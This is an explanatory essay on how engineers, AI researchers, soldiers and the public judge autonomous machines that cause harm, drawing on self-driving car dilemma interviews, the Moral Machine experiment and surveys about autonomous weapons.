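# How designers and engineers judge autonomous machines that cause harm

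## What does it mean to judge a machine's behaviour, and who does the judging?

Autonomous machines are robots, vehicles, weapons and software agents that select actions without a person approving each one. Some of their actions injure people, make them ill or kill them, and some destroy the machine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the first publications on the ethics of such machines to the early 2000s. Psychologists have since studied how people judge the machines' behaviour. The participants in these studies include soldiers, students, the general public, and designers and engineers, meaning anyone who researches, programs, builds, tests or specifies autonomous machines. Designers' opinions of harmful actions are of special interest because designers may be able to make a machine act that way.

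### Machine ethics and roboethics

Machine ethics is the study of how a machine should act, while roboethics is the study of how people should act when they make and use machines. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and four years later a European network of robotics researchers produced a "roadmap" for the field with contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. Veruggio explains in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that the contributors deliberately left aside the robot's own "artificial ethics" and dealt with the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots.

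Not everyone uses these labels. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, call the human branch "AI ethics" or "robot ethics" and consider it by far the larger of the two. Veruggio (2012), in *Roboethics*, points to another sense of "robot ethics", in which robots would reason about right and wrong for themselves and bear the responsibility that now falls on their designers.

Researchers in machine ethics often speak of an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe four levels of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. An assembly-line robot that takes over somebody's job merely has an ethical impact. An aircraft autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers made it safe, but its software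 contains no moral premises. An explicitly ethical machine uses moral premises to choose its actions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that only humans currently count as one.

A designer's judgements belong to both fields, because they can concern the machine's conduct or people's. For example, an engineer might think that a delivery robot should brake for a dog even if the parcel breaks, and can write that view into the control software. The same engineer might also think that nobody should sell the robot until it can tell a dog from a paper bag, which is a judgement about people's conduct. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that machine ethics has so far been an extension of its designers' ethics, since engineers choose the values a product follows and how they train it to follow them. Winfield and colleagues make the related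 point that a robot cannot mean well, so the good intentions behind its ethical behaviour must be its designers'.

A designer's opinion can influence a machine's actions quite indirectly, though. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues describe two ways of building such machines. Engineers can write constraints that block certain actions, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or they can train the machine on a large set of moral problems with the desired answers, in which case nobody writes the rule down. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the older criteria for artificial moral agents obsolete, because those criteria relied on machines being transparent and following rules. Lu concedes that designers often cannot predict what their systems will do in a given situation. The people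 who rate a trained system's answers during training also supply some of its moral judgements, and they need not be engineers.

### Four questions about one robot

An invented case shows how much the judgement of a machine's behaviour depends on the question asked. A warehouse robot is carrying a heavy crate down a ramp when its brake fails. If it drops the crate, it will stop, but the falling crate has a 30 per cent chance of injuring a worker beside the ramp. If it doesn't, it will roll on towards two workers at the bottom, each of whom has a 20 per cent chance of injury. The robot has no time to do anything else, and any injury will be a broken leg.

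A researcher could ask whether it is permissible for the robot to drop the crate, or what the robot should do. If the robot has already rolled on, the researcher could ask how wrong that was, or who is to blame.

Ana, an imaginary safety engineer, thinks the robot may either drop the crate or roll on, since each action endangers somebody and she knows of no rule that excludes either. She thinks it should drop the crate, because she expects fewer injuries that way. The robot rolls on, and a worker breaks a leg. Ana doesn't call the action wrong, because she considers it permissible, though worse than dropping the crate. But she blames the manager who cancelled the brake inspection. Her answers are consistent, yet researchers would record her as lenient if they asked only about wrongness and as severe if they asked only about blame.

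Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews the wordings psychologists have used and sorts them into evaluations ("how bad?"), norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame judgements. "Permissible" and "should" both fall under norm judgements, which people usually make about actions not yet taken. Wrongness mostly applies to intentional violations of a moral norm. Blame draws on more information, including who caused the outcome, what their reasons were, and whether they could and should have prevented it, so people can also blame someone for an accident.

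Some evidence suggests that ordinary respondents separate these questions much as Ana does. In a 2015 experiment that Malle describes, participants read a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. This is the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person is the only way to save others. Some participants were asked whether switching was permissible, and 65 per cent said yes. The others were asked whether it was wrong, and 49 per cent said yes. If "wrong" simply meant "impermissible", that figure should have been about 35 per cent.

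Other studies found no such separation. Malle cites one in which people gave very similar ratings whether they judged violations as wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and another that found no mean differences between five wordings. Malle replies that these studies asked about past actions and used rating scales, both of which could make the answers more alike. That is plausible, but nobody has yet run the full comparison, and the effect of wording may be small in many settings. Even so, a gap of 14 percentage points is large enough to make it unwise to compare one study's "permissible" directly with another's "not wrong".

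*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that how much weight people give to an agent's state of mind depends on their culture and on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. Judging a robot is more complicated because people may disagree about whether it has a state of mind at all.

### Three ethical theories in the warehouse

Moral philosophers commonly distinguish three broad approaches to what makes an action right: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

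Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being or, in a case like this, the least harm. Dropping the crate exposes one person to a 30 per cent risk of injury, so the expected number of injuries is 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. Rolling on exposes two people to a 20 per cent risk each, which gives 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so on this view the robot should drop the crate.

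The result depends on what one counts. Suppose an injury from the falling crate typically takes ten weeks to heal, while one from a collision at the bottom takes five. The expected recovery time is then 0.30 × 10 = 3 weeks if the robot drops the crate and 0.40 × 5 = 2 weeks if it rolls on, so by this measure it should roll on. Fisher and colleagues raise this kind of problem when they ask how a machine should choose between a grave harm to one person and a lesser harm to several. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that consequences are hard to identify in advance, and that computing them can be too demanding when a machine needs an answer in time.

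Deontologists judge an action by duties, rules and rights. One duty might be never to direct a danger at someone who was not already in its path. The worker beside the ramp is safe unless the robot drops the crate, so this duty forbids the drop and the robot must roll on. The expected number of injuries has little influence on this verdict. If the risk to each of the two workers rose to 50 per cent, the expected number of injuries from rolling on would be 1.0, more than three times the figure for dropping the crate, and the duty would still forbid the drop.

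A different deontological principle can give a different answer. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means to an end. Dropping the crate does not use the worker as a means, because the crate would stop the robot even if the worker were not there. Duties can also conflict, for instance if the robot must never release a load near a person and must never drive at one. Engineers can rank the duties or build what Tolmeijer and colleagues call a hybrid, which might follow the rules until they conflict and then minimise harm. On the ramp each rule excludes one option, so the hybrid would choose the lesser harm, 0.30 against 0.40, and drop the crate.

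Virtue ethicists ask what a benevolent, fair and careful person would do at the controls, but they have no formula for settling conflicts between these virtues. Benevolence favours dropping the crate, which has the lower total expected harm. Fairness may favour rolling on, because dropping the crate puts a 30 per cent risk on one person to spare two others a 20 per cent risk each.

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what it would mean for a warehouse robot to have a character. The engineer does have one, so a virtue ethicist might well judge the engineer instead. If a brake fails on one trip in 10,000, two independent brakes will both fail on one trip in 100 million. A conscientious engineer would have fitted a second brake, which would almost certainly have kept the workers out of danger.

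Experimenters generally call a judgement utilitarian if it favours the option with the least total harm, and deontological if it treats a duty, rule or right as forbidding an act even when the act would reduce total harm. These labels describe a person's answer but do not show how the person reached it.

Rule utilitarians choose the rules that will do the most good over time and stick to them. Suppose a warehouse forbids its robots to drop loads. The workers know this and keep clear of the ramps, so the risk to each of the two falls to 10 per cent. Rolling on now produces 0.20 expected injuries, compared with 0.30 for dropping the load. A rule utilitarian and a strict deontologist would both tell the robot to roll on, but for different reasons. Fisher and colleagues point out that competing theories can recommend the same actions, and they leave open whether a machine needs the right reasons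 or only the right behaviour.

### How researchers collect the answers

Many studies use vignettes, short written cases whose details the researcher varies. Half the participants might read about the warehouse robot, and the other half might read the same case with a human forklift driver in place of the robot. A computer assigns each person to a version at random.

People differ in more ways than any researcher could list, from their age to whether a machine has ever injured them. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across the two groups, so if the groups answer differently, the most likely cause is the one detail the researcher changed. If participants had picked their own version, robot enthusiasts might all have picked the robot, and their enthusiasm could have affected the results.

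Whether two groups can be said to answer "roughly evenly" depends partly on the size of the study. Suppose 100 engineers read each version, and 60 in the robot group call dropping the crate permissible, against 45 in the driver group. If the change of agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. With only 20 engineers in each group, and 12 saying yes against 9, chance would produce a gap as large as that about four times in ten. Working engineers are harder to recruit than online volunteers, so small samples are a serious problem in studies of their views.

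*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) varied whether the agent was a human, a company or a robot, whether it knew it was causing harm, and whether it actually caused harm. Participants rated the act almost equally wrong for all three agents, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in nearly every condition. *Innocence over utilitarianism* varied the victims in eight experiments with 3,752 participants. People thought better of a robot's decision to rescue one innocent accident victim than of a decision to rescue two people who were culpable for the accident, a preference that a vignette with anonymous victims would not have revealed.

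This control makes vignettes less realistic. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, describes trolley problems as thought experiments with a few fixed options and an agent who has perfect knowledge, and doubts that a real driver or autonomous car will ever have to solve one. The warehouse case is unrealistic in the same way. No engineer would know that the risks were exactly 30 and 20 per cent, and many would rather discuss the brake than choose between the options given.

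In attitude surveys, people rate how far they agree with general statements, such as "a weapon should never select its own targets". A good survey can estimate how common an opinion is within a group if the people who reply resemble those who do not. It cannot easily establish what causes the opinion, because the researcher has not varied anything. Wording is also a problem in surveys. "Permissible" and "not forbidden" are logically equivalent, but Malle notes that ordinary people do not answer as if they were.

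Interviews let people explain themselves and reject the premise of a question, as when researchers discuss trolley cases with vehicle engineers. Twenty interviews can reveal a reason that no questionnaire had included, but they cannot show how many engineers share it. Q-methodology falls between interviews and questionnaires. People rank statements against one another, and researchers then use statistics to group those who rank them alike.

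### Whose judgement is it?

Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but the participants may still differ from people outside it. Even the results of a flawless experiment on psychology students may not apply to other people.

This matters because people are connected to the harm in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on risk analysis, recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who may benefit from it and who makes the decisions. In the warehouse, the workers are exposed, the owner benefits, and the engineer has made at least some of the decisions, so the three may not agree about the crate.

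Engineers know how brakes fail and what sensors miss, but they may also have an employer to defend. AI researchers may understand learning systems very well without having released a product that could injure someone. Engineering students have some of the same training but have not yet had to answer for an accident. Soldiers work under orders and the laws of war, and an autonomous weapon could save their lives or kill them. Regulators have to set rules that cover thousands of cases at once. Members of the public are the passengers, patients and bystanders. They usually know the least about the technology, but that does not mean engineers' views should simply override theirs. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may be imposing it on a culture with different values.

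Engineers also differ among themselves. Veruggio reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among roboticists. Some were interested in long-term, global questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and some in more immediate ones such as helping elderly people. Others regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no moral or social responsibility in it. This last group is presumably the least likely to answer a questionnaire about ethics, so even a survey sent only to engineers may underrepresent it.

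## What do vehicle engineers want a self-driving car to do when a death is unavoidable?

Vehicle engineers disagree about what the car should do. The most detailed record of their views comes from the University of Basel, where researchers interviewed 46 experts between March 2022 and July 2023 about cars that cannot avoid killing somebody. The experts mentioned the number of lives at stake more often than any other factor. But some wanted the car to obey the rules of the road even if more people died, and others wanted it to protect the pedestrian because the passenger had accepted the risks of travelling.

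Thirty-three of the 46 had worked directly on autonomous vehicles, for example by writing path-planning algorithms, testing cars on public roads or running a company that develops them. Ten had more general experience of automation or traffic control, and three were regulators. The researchers did not report the groups separately, so a given opinion may come from someone who has never designed a car.

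### The bend and the boulder

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) describes the two vignettes that the interviewers used. In the first, an autonomous car rounds a blind bend, finds two pedestrians on the road, and must hit and kill one of them. The interviewer said nothing about who the pedestrians were, and asked what the expert would like to know about them before programming the car's response. This let the experts name the features they cared about instead of choosing from a list.

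In the second vignette, a boulder falls in front of a car travelling at speed. If the car hits the boulder, its occupant will die. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill a pedestrian.

Once an expert had answered, the interviewer altered the details to try to change the answer. The interviewer might add people to the car, the road or the pavement, make somebody a child or pregnant, or put one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Suppose an expert wants the car to hit the boulder because the pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger. The interviewer could then put four more people in the car. If the expert now wants the car to swerve, they must think five deaths outweigh the pedestrian's innocence. If they still want it to hit the boulder, they are holding to a principle that the number of deaths does not easily override.

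Thirteen experts kept their answers to both vignettes and eight changed both. Six changed only their answer about the bend, and two only their answer about the boulder. Eleven wavered without settling on a new answer, and the remaining six gave no usable answer. In total, 14 experts changed their minds about the bend and 10 about the boulder. The boulder vignette may give people a firmer principle to rely on, because it sets a passenger against a bystander. But the comparison is rough, since the interviewers nearly always started with the bend and tailored their changes to the vignettes for each expert.

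The distinction between changing and wavering is also unclear. Milford and colleagues use the same remark, about saving a school bus full of children instead of one person, as an example of both. They attribute it to participant 12 in one place and to participant 9 in another. In the longer version, the speaker adds that the choice is "still really hard".

Some of the six experts without a usable answer objected to the question. One pointed out that braking and steering are continuous, so a car has more than two options. Another wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles. A third would toss a coin, and would stop the technology altogether unless such cases were very rare. Milford and colleagues describe the six as evasive, but distributing risk is a moral position, and so is tossing a coin, which gives each pedestrian an equal chance of survival.

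Other experts thought these dilemmas would be too rare to take seriously. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports on the 24 experts from the same project who worked in Switzerland. Fifteen of them brought up collisions, and six of those fifteen held this view. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including the argument that they won't happen. Rarity is a good reason to spend more effort on brakes than on crash ethics, but it doesn't settle what the software should do in the rare case, and the car will do something even if no engineer has thought about it.

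### Lives, rules and risk

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives as a reason. Some thought it better for one person to die than several, all else being equal. Participant 44 would save a thousand people over one and saw no strong reason to answer differently for two against one. Participant 8 applied a much stricter standard, though they accepted the case of a plane whose emergency landing saved all the passengers but hit a fisherman's boat.

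Others had practical reasons. Participant 14 argued that a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's, so it is safer to steer towards the individual and give the group more room. This argument would no longer hold if a car's sensors and software could track everybody in a crowd.

Milford and colleagues count 17 experts who referred to minimising deaths when explaining their answers, but not all 17 want the car to do this. Of the 16 remarks they print on the subject, eight are from experts who changed their minds, seven are from experts who stayed uncommitted, and one is from participant 36, who rejected the idea and compared it to taking a healthy person's organs to save ten patients.

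Ten experts gave priority to the rules of the road. Participant 16 would rather program a car to hit a person who was on the road illegally than to cross a double yellow line and hit somebody else. Participant 31 would keep the car off the pavement even if several passengers died. Participant 41 disagreed and thought the idea of jaywalking was unethical because it takes public space away from people.

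Participant 11 had a different reason for keeping to the rules. If engineers let the car leave its lane in one situation, they will have to list every other situation where it may do so, and no list will be complete. Swerving may also cause a worse crash. This reasoning is close to rule utilitarianism. An expert who thinks this way can program a car to let more people die in a particular crash while still trying to reduce total deaths.

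Experts seem more flexible about traffic rules when nobody has to die. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 vehicle experts, 12 academics and six people from industry. In their example, a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law. This is compatible with what the rule-followers in Basel said, because crossing the line into an empty lane may endanger nobody, and participant 16 was talking about crossing it to hit someone.

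Ten of the Basel experts considered who was responsible for the danger or had accepted the risk. Eight defended their answer about the boulder by arguing that the passenger had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not, and they kept to that answer however many people the interviewer put in the car. Participant 45 applied this argument even to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. A parent's consent is much weaker than a passenger's own, and anyone who relies on it is in effect giving priority to bystanders whether or not the passengers agreed to the risk. At the bend, the same reasoning counted against the pedestrian for Participants 5 and 6, who thought that somebody on the wrong side of the road bore some responsibility for the crash.

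Five experts wanted to know what sort of people the potential victims were. Participant 42 would ask how valuable each person was to society and how badly others would miss them. Participant 18 would save one delightful individual over five serial killers.

Milford and colleagues interpret these answers, and many of those about numbers, as concern for the community as a whole. Participant 42 certainly had society in mind. The evidence for the others is thin, because it consists largely of phrases such as "least impact possible" and "less painful", which could just as well refer to the victims. When participant 44 spoke of minimising "damage", the researchers explained in brackets that this meant the number of lives.

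Only three experts insisted that the car should protect its occupant no matter what. Participant 25 argued that human drivers try to save themselves and nobody blames them for it, so an autonomous car should be allowed to do the same. Participant 46 had heard from several companies that the people inside the vehicle come first. This is partly a prediction about what manufacturers will sell, and someone could make that prediction without approving of the priority.

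Milford and colleagues suggest that more experts might favour the occupant if they imagined themselves in the car. They cite a survey of 460 people who were utilitarian when only pedestrians were in danger but reluctant to sacrifice themselves as passengers. Their suggestion is plausible, but the interviews did not test it.

### Who makes the decision?

*‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports what the same 46 experts thought about a machine deciding that somebody should die. Sixteen said the decision really comes from outside the car. Several of them named the car's designers or programmers, and others mentioned its training data. Participant 8 compared this training to a person's upbringing. Participant 6 compared the car to a lion, which can kill people but which nobody expects to follow moral rules.

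Some experts found it unacceptable for a machine to make such decisions. They thought it would lack empathy and gut feeling, and participant 9 said a machine with a moral compass would be "just weird". Participant 17 complained that every car would do the same thing, whereas human drivers would each decide differently. Six experts worried that nobody could trace how the software had reached its decision. Participant 11 wanted a human to approve either the action or the rule behind it.

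The complaint about uniformity is odd, since few pedestrians would want their survival to depend on which driver they met. Milford and colleagues point out that it is hard to see how engineers could vary the responses of emotionless cars except by making them random. A better reason to worry about uniformity is that a software error would affect every car at once, but the experts do not seem to have made this argument.

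Experts who preferred machines often had a low opinion of human drivers. Participant 24 thought that a driver in an emergency only has time for a reflex, not a real decision, while a car could understand its surroundings better, though they doubted that cars at the time could do this yet. Participant 39, who worked for a vehicle operator, said that changing how every driver behaves near a school would take 40 years, but a software update could change all the cars by the next day. Participant 45 thought that some bereaved families might find a death easier to accept if there was no "face to blame".

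These advantages also led some experts to expect more of machines. Participant 29 wanted to hold cars to a higher standard than people because cars would have more information and more time to use it. Participants 7 and 20 preferred the machine only if they could know how it made its choices.

It is consistent to believe both that programmers make the car's decisions and that nobody can trace those decisions, though Milford and colleagues see a contradiction. Engineers can choose the training data and approve the car for the road without knowing what it will do at a particular bend. They would then be responsible for releasing a car whose behaviour they could not predict.

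Many experts did not want to settle the matter alone. Milford and colleagues found that 12 of the 24 in Switzerland thought they, as programmers or designers, would bear some moral responsibility for the car's behaviour. Yet only two thought their own moral views would be a suitable guide for programming how the car should act in a crash; eight disagreed and four were unsure. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework, and Participant 9 would refuse to program the choice without clear guidelines.

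### An engineering society's verdict

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has published some guidance in *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, its ethics board's ruling on an invented case in which an engineer advises a car manufacturer about unavoidable crashes. The car could protect its passengers as well as possible and perhaps kill a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Or it could steer into something like a telephone pole, which would probably injure some passengers seriously but not kill them. NSPE approved the ruling in February 2017 and presented it to its members again in *Ethics Crash Course* (2020).

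Most of the ruling is about the engineer's conduct. The engineer must raise any safety concerns, look for technical ways to reduce the risks and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone uses the system. The board says the car's main ethical obligation is "to minimize harm to affect the least number of persons".

Minimising harm and minimising the number of people affected are different goals, and they can conflict in the board's example. Suppose the car has three passengers, who would all break their legs if it hit the pole, while hitting the pedestrian would kill one person. Hitting the pole would do less harm but affect more people. The board presumably wanted the car to hit the pole, but it did not explain how to weigh a death against several injuries, which an engineer would need to know.

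The ruling also does not settle either of the Basel vignettes in its original form, because exactly one person dies whatever the car does. The board based its ruling on an engineer's duties to put public safety first and to do no harm. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), it can be unclear how the duty of public safety applies to a particular case, and professional codes offer little specific guidance on self-driving cars.

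### What the public chose

For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used a website to survey a much larger group. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose what the self-driving car should do. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each. NSPE's *Researchers Test the Moral Dilemmas of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) mistakenly gives the number of participants as 40 million.

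The crashes varied in nine ways. The potential victims could be humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally. The car could also stay on course or swerve. Because several of these features changed at once, the researchers used a statistical method, conjoint analysis, to estimate how much each one affected a character's chance of survival. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means that visitors choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent.

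Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, so they do not seem to have shared the conviction of the eight Basel experts who refused to let the car swerve onto the pavement. Age was not a main theme in the Basel interviews, although the interviewers sometimes raised it.

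In 2017 a German government commission published the first official guidelines on such crashes. They prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the public's preference for saving the young. Researchers disagree about whether the guidelines allow a car to save more lives by sacrificing innocent people. Milford and colleagues think they forbid it, and conclude that the experts who favoured saving more lives were opposing the guidelines. Awad and colleagues think the guidelines leave the possibility open. Awad and colleagues also quote a rule that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which supports the experts who would protect the pedestrian from the boulder.

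The main objection to the Moral Machine is that it did not let visitors say that the car should treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When other participants could also choose to treat the two groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so. In a separate study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and other personal features.

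Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the wording had made equality more attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, but the equal-treatment option did not. Bigman and Gray had also tried a version in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and social status.

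Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. These visitors still favoured humans, more lives, the young and people who crossed legally, but they now wanted the car to treat people of high and low status equally. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result. However, the pattern was similar among visitors who moved the slider.

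The preference for saving more lives holds up even when people can choose equal treatment. In Bigman and Gray's main study, it was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most popular answer. Preferences about who the victims are look much less reliable, which is a reason for caution about the five Basel experts who cared about character. Their interviewers asked what they would like to know about the pedestrians, and that question suggests that something about the pedestrians should matter. The expert who proposed a coin toss was in effect asking for equal treatment, but the researchers excluded that answer as unusable.

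### Would other engineers agree?

The Basel experts worked mainly in Switzerland, Italy, Germany, Britain and the United States. A few had Chinese or Indian backgrounds but worked in the West. The Moral Machine gives some idea of how much region could matter. Awad and colleagues compared preferences in 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, while the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories France influenced. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

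People in individualistic cultures also had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and people in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These are only correlations, and the website's visitors were self-selected. Even so, saving more lives and obeying the rules were two of the most common themes among the Basel experts, who worked mostly in rich, individualistic countries. Engineers in Indonesia or Brazil might well give these considerations less weight.

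The recruitment method is another problem. The researchers approached some experts themselves and found others by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest more people to interview. People tend to suggest colleagues, who may share their opinions. Suryana and colleagues recruited partly this way too, and 18 of the 35 experts they first contacted took part.

The Basel figures can't show how common each opinion is among vehicle engineers. Of the 46 experts, 17 mentioned the number of lives. Even if the 46 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, and snowball sampling makes the uncertainty larger. The interviewers also didn't ask everyone about every consideration, so an expert who didn't mention one may still have agreed with it.

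The sample is better suited to finding out which reasons experts have. The researchers continued until interviews produced no significant new findings, then held two more in each of the Swiss and international groups to check. So it is fairly safe to say that some Western vehicle experts would sacrifice passengers to protect a bystander, and that some would let more people die rather than break a traffic rule. It is less clear whether experts reason differently from laypeople, a hypothesis included in the project's archive record, *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts* (Elger, 2025). To test it, researchers would have to ask ordinary drivers and pedestrians about the bend and the boulder too, and question their answers just as closely.

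## Do the people who build AI and robots accept machines that kill in war?

Most people who build AI and robots and have answered surveys do not accept machines that kill in war, although many of them would do other military work. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports an early online survey from 2007 that compared the views of robotics researchers with those of soldiers, policymakers and the public. Its results are now mainly of historical interest.

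The US Army paid for the research. Arkin's laboratory was also designing an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep a robot within the laws of war. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 234 had experience of robotics research, 127 of the military and 69 of policymaking. Moshkina and Arkin counted the 116 people with no such experience as the public. The other groups overlap, and 27 per cent of the roboticists also had a military background. Participants volunteered after seeing a notice in a robotics newsletter, a magazine or an online group, or after hearing Arkin speak, so they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues.

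Moshkina and Arkin distinguished three levels of autonomy: a human soldier, a robot that a soldier controls, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. Participants rated each one in six roles, such as reconnaissance and crowd control. They also rated each one in open warfare and covert operations, at home and abroad. Only this second set of questions mentioned taking human life. The table gives the percentage of each group who found each option acceptable, averaged over these situations.

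| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Military | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Policymakers | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| Public | 64 | 49 | 25 |

The roboticists were nearly as reluctant as the public, and the six-point difference over autonomous robots could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Soldiers and policymakers were more willing to use autonomous robots, but they were also more willing to send human soldiers. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous robot reduced acceptance by 34 percentage points among roboticists, 35 in the military, 36 among policymakers and 39 among the public. The groups therefore differed in how willing they were to accept killing in war generally, but hardly at all in how much worse they thought it was to leave the decision to a machine.

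Acceptance depended more on the robot's task than on the respondent's occupation. Among roboticists, 88 per cent accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, but only 31 per cent accepted one for crowd control, where it might use force on civilians.

Two-thirds of the roboticists wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers. Fifty-six per cent thought it would be appropriate for a robot to refuse an unethical order, though 19 per cent strongly disagreed. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 71 per cent would hold its designer significantly responsible, compared with 42 per cent if a soldier had been controlling the robot.

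These figures probably overstate how many people accepted such robots. In the questions about roles, Moshkina and Arkin described the autonomous robot as following the same rules of engagement as a soldier, which many critics doubt it could do. Also, of the 87 people who didn't finish the survey, 43 per cent stopped at the questions about roles and situations. Moshkina and Arkin think the subject made these people uncomfortable.

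### The weapon, its use and the work of building it

Moshkina and Arkin asked when people would accept the use of a robot, which is a different question from whether such a robot should exist or whether they would help build it.

Surveying engineers only on whether they would work on a weapon can misrepresent whether they accept it. Suppose a navy wants a gun that shoots down incoming missiles without a sailor's order. Mara, an imaginary engineer, finds the gun itself acceptable because a sailor would react too slowly, but thinks it would be wrong to leave it switched on near an airport, where it might fire at a passenger plane. She refuses to work on it because she doesn't trust this navy to switch it off, so she would be counted as an opponent of the gun. Her colleague thinks nobody should have such a gun, but would be counted as a supporter for taking a job on the project to make it less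 likely to hit a plane.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI researchers whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on military applications. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three applications: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics.

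Fifty-eight per cent of the researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance and 6 per cent for logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average answers were −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics, so on average they slightly supported logistics work. Software that helps deliver ammunition also helps an army kill people, but the respondents may have minded it less because a person would still choose the targets, or because the same software helps deliver food and medicine.

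Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed work on autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of these opponents, 75 per cent said they would avoid the project themselves, 42 per cent would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 per cent would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 per cent of all respondents, which implies that about 74 per cent of respondents opposed the work at least somewhat (0.31 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.74). A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online. However, saying that one would resign is much easier than resigning, and most of these people had probably never had to consider it.

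The researchers who worked in the United States trusted the US military much less than the American public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave it an average of 0.73 for how far they trusted it to shape AI in the public interest, while the public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey with similar questions. A difference in trust could lead two people to disagree about building a weapon even if they agreed about when it would be right to use it. But the comparison did not cover work on weapons, so it does not show that the public would be happier for researchers to do it.

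Conference papers are also a poor way to find engineers who make products. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lean towards theoretical research, and the people who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not reply.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies, most of them engineers, for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* Thirty-eight per cent felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative. The two phrases in the title are respondents' reasons for and against taking such work. Respondents more often cited interesting research and the chance to do good as reasons for, and how the Pentagon might use the technology as a reason against. They preferred humanitarian projects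 to battlefield ones.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Aiken and colleagues did not ask directly about autonomous weapons. One of the battlefield projects they asked about would have given soldiers augmented-reality headsets, and an engineer could be willing to design those but still resign over a drone that chose its own targets.

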